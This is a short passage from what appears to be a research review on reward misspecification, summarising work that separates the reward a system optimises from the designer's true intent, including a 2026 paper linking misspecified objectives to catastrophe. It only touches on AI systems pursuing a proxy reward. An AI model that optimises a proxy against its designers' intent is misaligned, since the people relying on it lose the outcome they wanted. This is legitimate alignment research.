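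They expected that asking the designer further questions would be important, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extended the method to do so. Later work still distinguishes the written reward from the true one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the true reward as unknown and the reward the system optimises as an approximation of it. *GIFT* (2026) addresses robots whose learned rewards give arbitrary values to situations missing from the training data. It bases the reward on what the person is trying to achieve rather than on correlations that happened to hold in training.
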